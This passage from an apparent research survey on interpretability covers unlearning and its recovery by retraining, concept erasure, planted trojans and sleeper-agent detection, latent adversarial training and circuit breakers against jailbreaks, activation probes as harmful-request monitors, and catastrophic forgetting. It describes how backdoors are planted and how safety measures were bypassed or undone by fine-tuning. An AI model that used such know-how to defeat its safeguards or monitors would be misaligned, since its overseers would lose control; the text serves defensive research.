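EMBER's resistance to retraining may have a similar explanation. Setting δ to 1 subtracts the concept's estimated share of an embedding, but erasure kept improving until δ was about 50, which pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction. An edited model may then fail to recognise a word like "Hogwarts" and so never use the facts stored in later layers. On five concepts, EMBER on its own changed at most a few hundred token embeddings, yet Llama's accuracy after retraining was 52.6%, compared with 67.9% for RMU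 and 74.2% for CRISP. This result is useful for preventing recovery, but it is weak evidence that the facts are gone. Suslik and colleagues concede that an attacker could get around the edit in some models, and that the edit would not suppress the same concept in other languages.

### Erasing concepts from an image generator

Image generators can also stop producing an output without losing what produces it. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues (2024), changes the cross-attention layers, which carry information from the prompt to the image. Orgad and colleagues count it among the validated practical results of interpretability because it drew on findings about what these layers do.

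To erase Van Gogh's style, UCE changes a weight matrix W so that the text embedding for "Van Gogh" produces the output for a neutral phrase such as "art". It minimises

Σ ‖W′c − v\*‖² + Σ ‖W′c′ − Wc′‖²,

where c stands for embeddings of concepts to erase, v\* for the neutral outputs, and c′ for concepts to preserve. This has the same form as MEMIT's objective, with text embeddings as keys, so the same formula solves it.

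The solution is exact for the chosen embeddings but does not account for other embeddings that lead to the same images. Minh Pham and colleagues (2023) used optimisation to find such embeddings for UCE and six other methods, and recovered images of erased concepts without changing the weights. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that UCE failed to erase concepts effectively in SDXL, a larger image generator, even before any attempt at recovery.

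In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), two SAE-based methods resisted adversarial prompts for nudity better than UCE did, but ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons associated with a concept to zero, did best. SAE features are therefore not always better targets for erasure than neurons, despite FeatureErase's advantage on private facts. Adversarial prompts leave the weights unchanged, so these results cannot show whether retraining would restore the concept.

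### What a failed recovery proves

If retraining restores facts that it could not have taught, the weights must still have contained them. A failure to restore them does not prove that they were erased. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of the facts might not expose the others.

They tested a milder version of this by making a model hide some invented birthdays while still stating others. The model had learned the hidden birthdays to 98% accuracy. Unlearning reduced this to 35% and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can detect fairly selective hiding. But this case was artificial and may not resemble what other unlearning methods do.

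Failure to recover knowledge may also mean that the tester did not try hard enough. RepNoise is a method meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material less effective. Deeb and Roger searched a wider range of training settings and recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as from the original. Suslik and colleagues used one retraining setting throughout, so the 35% for SNMF with EMBER is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

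The test requires independent facts, meaning facts that reveal nothing about one another, so it covers less than the word "unlearning" suggests. Abilities such as programming do not divide into independent parts. A tester can measure how much training it takes to restore such an ability, but it is difficult to tell whether the model recovered the ability or learned it again.

Resistance to recovery is still useful if overcoming it takes a lot of effort. A developer can treat a result such as "no recovery after two passes through the data" as a minimum for the effort required, but not as proof that the knowledge was removed.

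### Keeping knowledge out or in a known place

Developers can avoid much of this problem by acting before or during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt, and developers cannot apply the method to a model that is already trained.

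This test differs somewhat from Deeb and Roger's because the fine-tuning text can teach the model what it lacks. It measures how much training it takes to add the knowledge, not whether the knowledge was already there. The results also come from different topics and much more retraining than those for PISCES or EMBER, so the methods cannot be ranked directly from these numbers.

Gradient routing, by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2024), lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls which part of the network stores it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask that depends on the example, so that text labelled as virology, for example, changes only a reserved part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training. Some virology text will go unlabelled, but the reserved part already handles the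 topic and tends to absorb much of what the model learns from that text.

Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it balanced removing biology against keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU.

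Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make unlearning last in a model that already exists, though not always. Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained a knowledgeable model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data, but a little fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability. A model can therefore answer as if it had never learned something while its weights still make that knowledge easy to relearn.

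A new, randomly initialised model trained on the outputs of an unlearned one copied its behaviour but not its hidden ability. UNDO, a variant that needs less computation, starts from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly replaced by noise. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting produced models that resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

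Little of this success comes from interpretability. Data filtering requires a way to classify documents, and distillation uses only the teacher's outputs. Gradient routing assumes that knowledge can have a location, but the developer chooses that location and doesn't need to discover how an ordinary network stores knowledge.

Interpretability methods have an advantage when retraining on this scale is too expensive. EMBER takes less than 20 seconds per concept to find the features and apply the edit in Llama-3.1-8B, not counting the search for good settings. PISCES requires less computation than RMU if someone has already trained the SAEs. These methods may be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private and wants a chatbot to stop discussing a topic, though it should also compare them with a filter on the chatbot's answers. If a developer is about to publish a model, much stronger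 evidence supports filtering the training data.

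## Robustness to planted flaws, misleading cues and unfamiliar inputs

Unlike someone who edits a fact or erases a topic, a developer who wants a robust model often doesn't know what to change, because a flaw may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried. The developer may need to find a flaw, remove it, or make a model or classifier work properly on new kinds of input. A method can succeed at one of these three tasks without helping with the others. In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper called finding a planted flaw an interpretability problem and removing it a robustness problem.

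### Finding planted flaws

A trojan, or backdoor, is a flaw that someone plants in a model during training so that it gives a wrong output when the input contains a particular trigger. Trojans make good tests of interpretability tools because the researchers who plant them know what the trigger is. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and measured how well various tools helped people identify the triggers.

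The classifier was ResNet50, a standard network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. To plant one trojan, the researchers pasted a smiley emoji into one in every 3,000 training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". Of the twelve trojans, four used pasted patches like this one, four used a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four used ordinary objects already in the pictures, such as forks. The patches and styles produced the planted label 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would do little to reveal the trojans.

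The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of these tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. A developer looking for an unknown flaw would not have such images.

Nine other tools need no images with the trigger. They search for patterns that make the network give a chosen answer, such as "bullfrog", and produce pictures of them. The researchers showed these pictures to 1,000 people, in groups of 100, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. One group saw the pictures from all nine tools, and each of the others saw the pictures from one tool. With any single tool, people chose correctly no more than 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and none of the tools generally worked for the style trojans.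 The group that saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks, inputs designed to fool a network. One adjusts an image generator until its pictures cause the mistake, and another then looks for natural photographs that produce similar activations. Neither requires anyone to explain how the network works. Visualising internal neurons linked to the planted answer helped people less than visualising the output neuron for that answer.

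Real flaws are probably harder to find than these results suggest. The tools started from the planted answer, the participants had a list of options, and networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. But the participants were members of the public, and an experienced engineer might learn more from the same pictures.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probes detected when a model was about to misbehave but did not identify the trigger. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, teams looked for an objective planted in a language model. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using SAEs.

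### Removing a misleading cue

A classifier can also learn a flaw that nobody planted if an irrelevant cue happens to predict the right answer in its training data. Most remedies need extra labelled examples in which the cue does not predict the right answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that does not need these examples.

They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

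SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss. A first-order estimate can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a feature, so Marks and colleagues combined gradients from ten points between the feature's current value and zero. This produced a circuit of 67 features. They read texts on which each feature was active, checked which words became more or less likely without it, judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the original biased data with those features still set to zero.

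The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data, in percent. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 in the gender column. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
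| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier's scores imply that its predictions followed gender for about three in four male nurses and female professors. SHIFT with retraining matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. It also did better than concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier's only inputs are an activation's similarities to a set of concept vectors.

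The procedure needed SAE features because the researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to judge them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse than SHIFT. More surprisingly, choosing SAE features by human judgement, without the balanced data, gave the same overall accuracy as choosing them with that data, and a higher score for the worst group.

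Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can remove a cue without anyone knowing in advance what it is. Their experiment did not fully test this, because the people judging the features had designed the data and knew that the cue was gender. A stricter test would use judges who knew only that the task was to recognise professions.

### Deleting the gendered words instead

SHIFT was also not compared with a simple text-based baseline in that experiment. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an online forum, adds one by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased training biographies and training a new classifier on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

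The post also compares the effects of removing two subsets of the SHIFT features. Removing only the 10 features found immediately after the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from features that can represent little more than individual words.

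Word deletion has a weakness too, because its accuracy depends on which layer the activations come from. With layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only the biased data would have had no direct way to tell that layer 1 was the better choice.

One reply to the post accepts the criticism but says the experiment still provides some information, because setting the features to zero could have failed to hide gender from the classifier and did not. The reply concedes that SHIFT may work only where deleting words would also work, and that this needs testing on other tasks. It adds that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about the cue before deleting the words. This is the best argument for SHIFT, and it makes the lack of a blind test more important.

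Later studies mostly used SHIFT to compare SAEs with one another. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) selects features automatically, using either a language model judge or a probe trained to predict the unwanted cue, and adds a set of Amazon reviews. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a gender probe to test combinations of SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that topic-specific SAEs improved accuracy in predicting professions by 1.7%, with features chosen by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data.

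These studies confirm that removing SAE features can make a classifier less dependent on gender, but choosing the features with gender labels gives up SHIFT's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need those labels. Anyone who has them could use LEACE, which requires no SAE and provably prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the professor-and-nurse biographies as a test, although deleting a few kinds of words nearly solves it.

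### Training against internal disturbances

A developer can also try to remove flaws without finding them. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains it to handle them, but often does not protect against other kinds of attack. Latent adversarial training, as described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), perturbs the model's activations instead of its input.

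Let f be the layers before the disturbance and g the layers after it. For an input x with correct output y, training minimises the average of

max L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, δ is the disturbance and ε limits its size. Each training step first searches for the most damaging δ, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output anyway.

Suppose a trojan's trigger raises one coordinate of an activation from 0 to 1, and later layers give the planted answer when it exceeds 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training has to find an input that contains the trigger. A latent attack can add 1 to the coordinate directly, so training can teach the later layers to ignore that coordinate without anyone knowing what the trigger looks like. But if ε, the limit on the attack's change, is only 0.3, the attack can't push the coordinate past 0.5 and so never activates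 the trojan.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, 2024) reports experiments on image classification, text classification and text generation. Latent training removed trojans without examples of their triggers. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both resistance to new attacks and performance on normal data. Compared with leaving the model alone, it takes extra computation to search for δ at every step, and the model may learn to resist disturbances that no input could produce.

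When developers know what kind of behaviour they want to prevent, they can aim the search at it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, 2024) describes a targeted version in which δ makes a chosen harmful response more likely, while training teaches the model to respond safely. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, better than models trained with R2D2, a strong form of adversarial training. The method also used orders of magnitude less computation.

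Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also train against harmful internal states, but without searching for disturbances. They fine-tune a LoRA to minimise a weighted sum of

max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) and ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖,

where x is text with harmful content, x′ is other text, h₀ is the original activation and h is the new one. The first term pushes activations on harmful text until they are at least perpendicular to the original ones, and the second keeps the rest unchanged. This resembles the unlearning method RMU. If the model starts to write something harmful, its activations go off course and the text usually becomes useless.

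Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by about 90%, with almost no loss on standard benchmarks, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. Later attacks got past both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training much more often than the original tests suggested.

Orgad and colleagues list latent adversarial training among the practical results of interpretability because it builds on findings about how models represent concepts internally. The connection is fairly loose, since an automatic search chooses how to disturb the model's internal activations, and nobody has to identify a concept or explain what the training changed. Circuit breakers, despite their name, also don't require a known circuit, only examples of harmful text.

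### SAE probes and linear probes on unfamiliar inputs

Another way to limit harm is to monitor the model's activations for signs of trouble. A monitor is useful only if it works on inputs unlike those in its training data. SAEs seemed promising for this because a probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which uses every coordinate of the activation.

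Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 on Gemma-2-9B. The task was to detect harmful user requests, even when a jailbreak disguised them. The training data also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The unfamiliar test data came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

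The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes based on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, an SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar data but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

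Part of the problem was information that the SAEs had discarded. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar test data. On unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with those trained further.

No method can clearly beat a linear probe with a nearly perfect score, so this test could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were better. Harder tasks are more informative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes were a useful addition to five ordinary kinds of probe. They used 113 datasets, with tasks from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they chose the probe with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data, first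 without SAE probes among the options and then with them.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also did not help when data was scarce or one class was rare. When many training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did not beat logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. On eight datasets with unfamiliar test inputs, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression.

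One of those tasks was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 in French and was not active on the French phrase at all. So a feature's label, such as "mentions of living rooms", can look accurate but be broader than what the feature represents. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model remove features that seemed irrelevant. This helped a little on two of the three tasks they tried, but far too little to make up for the drop on unfamiliar inputs.

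They also found why earlier results had looked better. Combining each feature's activity across the whole text, instead of reading only the last token, raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Adding a probe that learns which tokens to read lowered the share to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its conclusions as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

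SAEs were more useful for checking data. Smith and colleagues noticed a feature for question marks that separated harmful from harmless training examples very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, and the corrections also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. However, they could also find it without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on millions of words and looking at where it responded most strongly.

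### Predicting the model's own mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether a model's answer was correct from parts of its activations known to cause that answer.

One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that a model solves this by working out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best at locating such variables in MIB, finds the part of an activation that holds this information. It learns a matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so that moving the variable from one prompt to another means replacing the second prompt's activation with

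(I − QᵀQ)h₂ + QᵀQh₁,

where h₁ and h₂ are the two original activations. Training adjusts Q until this swap changes the answer as it should.

Huang and colleagues check the model's answer to a new prompt by copying that prompt's variable into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. They then measure how likely the model is, on average, to repeat the answer it gave to the new prompt. Suppose the new prompt gives prices in lira instead of dollars and the model answers "yes". If it also says "yes" in the dollar prompts after the swap, the answer probably came from the usual mechanism. If it does so only half the time, something else in the lira prompt, perhaps the unfamiliar symbol, affected the answer. A second method, value probing, reads the variable directly and treats a value close to a decision boundary as a sign that the answer is likely wrong.

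Across five tasks, including general-knowledge questions, both methods did about as well as the model's confidence scores on familiar inputs, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, the swapping method's average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, including confidence scores and ordinary probes.

The swapping method can still miss mistakes. If the model misreads a price of 7 lira as 70 and then compares it correctly with the bounds, the swap will reproduce the same wrong answer and make it look reliable. The method also requires labelled examples, pairs of prompts for training Q, and a hypothesis about how the model solves the task.

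### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect a property of the text, whereas Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether the model's answer was right. A mechanism that produces the answer is naturally informative about it, but may reveal much less about whether a user has harmful intentions, particularly if the model has no single mechanism for judging intentions.

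The features also came from different procedures. An SAE learns features that reconstruct activations, and the researchers then picked those that best separated the training examples. The "living room" feature passed this test easily because all the training sentences were in English. Distributed alignment search keeps a direction only if swapping it changes the model's answer correctly, so a feature that merely accompanies the right answer should fail. Similarly, AxBench found that the SAE features that best detected a concept were poor at controlling it through steering. Intervening on familiar prompts does not guarantee that a feature will work on unfamiliar ones, but it is a stronger test than correlation.

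The ordinary probes also had different training data. Smith and colleagues trained theirs on several jailbreaks and harmless disguises, which gave it examples of the kind of variation it was later tested on, whereas Huang and colleagues used only familiar prompts. A linear probe trained on prices in several currencies might do much better on lira, and comparing it with the swapping method would show how much of that method's advantage comes from knowing the mechanism.

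Together, these results are evidence against using SAE features as a general replacement for linear probes, which also need little enough compute to run in commercial products. Other uses of internal mechanisms may still be justified. The case for them is strongest where researchers already know how a model solves a task, and nobody has yet worked that out for recognising harmful intent.

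## Continual learning experiments on forgetting and unwanted change

Developers often keep training a model after its first release, which can have unintended effects. The model may lose an old ability, or learn an unwanted behavior along with a new skill. Researchers have studied what happens inside models in both cases and used their findings to design training methods.

### Two tasks and one weight

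Suppose a network has a single weight w, with a loss of (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1. Further training on B alone moves w to −1 and raises the loss on A from 0 to 4. This is a simple example of catastrophic forgetting in which no value of w solves both tasks.

Real networks have many weights, so a solution to both tasks often exists. If the loss on B were (w + u + 1)² instead, where u is a second weight that does not affect the loss on A, then w = 1 and u = −2 would solve both tasks. But training on B from w = 1 and u = 0 lowers both weights equally and stops at w = 0 and u = −1, which raises the loss on A to 1.

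To find such solutions, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, EWC minimises

L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θ\*ᵢ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information and estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight moved. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for the weights that A depends on. In the example, F is 2 for w and 0 for u, so w stays at 1 and u is free to reach −2. Equally stiff springs on both weights would solve neither task. With a penalty of 2(w − 1)² + 2u², training stops at w = 0.5 and u = −0.5, where the loss is 0.25 on A and 1 on B.

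Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Ordinary training forgot the earlier tasks, and pulling all weights equally strongly toward their old values prevented the network from learning new ones, but EWC did well on both. In a 2025 replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues also found much less forgetting with EWC, though new tasks were learned slightly more slowly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring human-level play as 1 point per game. The network's total stayed below 1 without EWC, but it learned several games with EWC. EWC was not solely responsible, because the network also had a few weights reserved for each game and a separate store of recent experience for each.

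EWC requires measuring how important each weight is, but not knowing what it does. It also considers each weight separately, so it cannot account for cases where changing two weights together would be harmless.

### Abilities under a wrapper

EWC assumes that forgetting happens because training overwrites the weights an old task needs. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning removes abilities. They trained small transformers to count a letter in a string, usually "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared exactly once more than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

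The fine-tuned models no longer output the number of "a"s, but several tests indicated that they still computed it. A linear probe could decode the number from the residual stream. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve performance on the old task, restored the old answers and made the model worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

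They also fine-tuned the models back to the original task, and the old ability usually returned much faster than it developed in models that had never had it. The results were similar for small language models that had learned to write stories with plot twists and then been trained not to. After one such procedure, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never learned to write them. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so only the speed of recovery is evidence here.

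Wrappers were clearest at learning rates a hundredth of those in the original training. At rates ten times higher, fine-tuning sometimes changed the attention patterns and made the old count harder to read with a probe. The tasks were also artificial, and a wrapper was an easy solution when the new task could reuse the old computation. The experiments show that a model can keep an ability after losing the behaviour, but they don't show that it always does.

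Jain and colleagues warned that further training, even for an unrelated purpose, could remove a wrapper that makes a model safe. They did not propose a remedy for forgetting.

### Forgetting in 150 steps

A model can also lose access to facts that are still in its weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

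Zheng and colleagues ran a recovery test to check whether the model had lost the facts. They retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100% when they ran the test after the first 150 steps on the new task, and 96% when they ran it at the end of that task. They call this apparent loss of knowledge spurious forgetting. They think the model keeps its knowledge but loses its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a kind of question.

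They then compared the directions in which the weights moved at each stage. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed them in a very different space, especially in the lowest layers and token embeddings. Shifts in the activations also seemed to start in the lowest layers and grow larger in higher layers.

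This suggested freezing the lowest layers during training on the new task. The table compares that remedy with others by the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Replay of questions the model generates | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
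| Freezing seven layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing did 31 percentage points better than EWC, whose importance scores barely distinguished the layers where the damage began from the others. But freezing recovered well under half of what the recovery test showed was still in the model. Replay, which mixes old data into the new training, worked far better when the old data was available.

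The best number of layers to freeze also varied. On TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes programming and mathematics, freezing three layers raised the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model learned 10,000 facts in ten stages, freezing one layer after the first stage raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing three from the start lowered it to 53.8%. A developer would therefore have to try several settings, but could do so without understanding why the lowest layers matter.

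Zheng and colleagues also prove, for stacked linear layers only, that the updates shift activations nearly perpendicular to the activations' main direction, which would leave the knowledge recoverable. The proof assumes that each weight change is perpendicular to the existing weights. They observed this pattern, but the proof doesn't explain why training produces it.

In an experiment on safety training, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted fell from 100% to zero after ten passes through ten examples telling it to be completely obedient. Ten passes through ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the share to about 99%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such reversals to task alignment that affects only the first few tokens of an answer, and proposes training that maintains this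 alignment over 10 to 20 tokens.

### Old tasks overshadowed by new ones

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal that specifies which task a model should perform. When a prompt contains several solved examples, such as words paired with their opposites, a few attention heads carry information about the task to the last token. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model fail. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects.

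They fine-tuned several chat models on sequences of tasks and tracked the function vectors for other abilities. An old task's vector usually moved away from the original as performance on the task fell, and tended to move back when performance recovered. In one sequence, similarity to the original vector explained 87% of the variation in the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

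Jiang and colleagues also added the original function vector to the activations of a fine-tuned model, which raised its HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average in one setting. In another setting, subtracting the function vector of the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new tasks overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

These interventions are better evidence than the correlation, but they do not rule out overwriting. The researchers tried five layers and reported the best result, and the gains were only partial. A vector that represents a task might also help a model that has forgotten nothing.

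Their remedy adds two penalties to the training loss. One keeps the outputs of the ten heads close to their values before the new task. The other keeps the model's predictions close to those of the earlier model with the new task's function vector added, so that the model learns the task through a signal it already has. The table shows scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat after a mixed sequence of classification and writing tasks, without and with these penalties. General ability is the average score on four to six tests not used in training.

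| Training method | General ability | General ability, with examples in the prompt | Trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.9 | 54.4 | – |
| LoRA | 47.6 → 50.2 | 37.2 → 53.0 | 54.3 → 57.9 |
| EWC | 44.5 → 50.7 | 41.7 → 55.7 | 55.9 → 55.9 |
| O-LoRA | 50.2 → 50.5 | 39.5 → 54.5 | 56.9 → 56.5 |
| Replay (InsCL) | 49.8 → 50.7 | 43.1 → 51.4 | 60.8 → 58.6 |

O-LoRA gives each task its own LoRA, perpendicular to the earlier ones. With every method, models lost the most in their ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and the penalties restored most or all of what was lost. This is the group's best result for a remedy that came from studying mechanisms, because it improved on both EWC and replay without using any data from the general tests.

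Replay alone still did best on the trained tasks, and adding the penalties lowered its score by 2.2 points. It was also at a disadvantage on the general tests because InsCL replays only earlier tasks from the sequence. Mixing in some general data might also protect general abilities and would be the natural baseline for this method. On TRACE, the scores for EWC and O-LoRA with the penalties are identical to two decimal places on all three measures, which suggests a copying error, so they need to be checked.

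Orgad and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting among the problems that persist or get worse as models grow. These experiments do not show forgetting getting worse with size, though they compare only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. With ordinary LoRA training, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost 3 to 5 points of general ability on each of three task sequences, while the 13-billion-parameter version lost 5 points on one sequence and gained 2 and 5 on the others. Forgetting also varied with the kind of task. Llama-3-8B lost 10.7 points after learning a sequence of writing tasks and 5.2 after classification tasks.

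### Choosing which weights may change

A developer can build a model in which each new fact needs only a few weights, instead of penalising changes to important weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of a million slots replaces one MLP layer. Each slot has a key and a value, as in Geva's interpretation of MLP layers, but here the designers built the memory in. For each token, each of four attention-like heads finds the 32 keys that best match the input, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their values.

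Training only the slots that a new fact uses is not enough, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula from document search. They give slot i the score

(c(i) / Σ c(j)) · log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)),

where c(i) is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, and n(i) is how many of those use the slot. They update only the slots with the highest scores. Suppose a batch uses slots 10,000 times in total and the background sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that the batch uses 100 times scores zero if every background batch uses it too. A slot that the batch uses 40 times scores 0.018 if only nine background batches use it, so training changes this one first.

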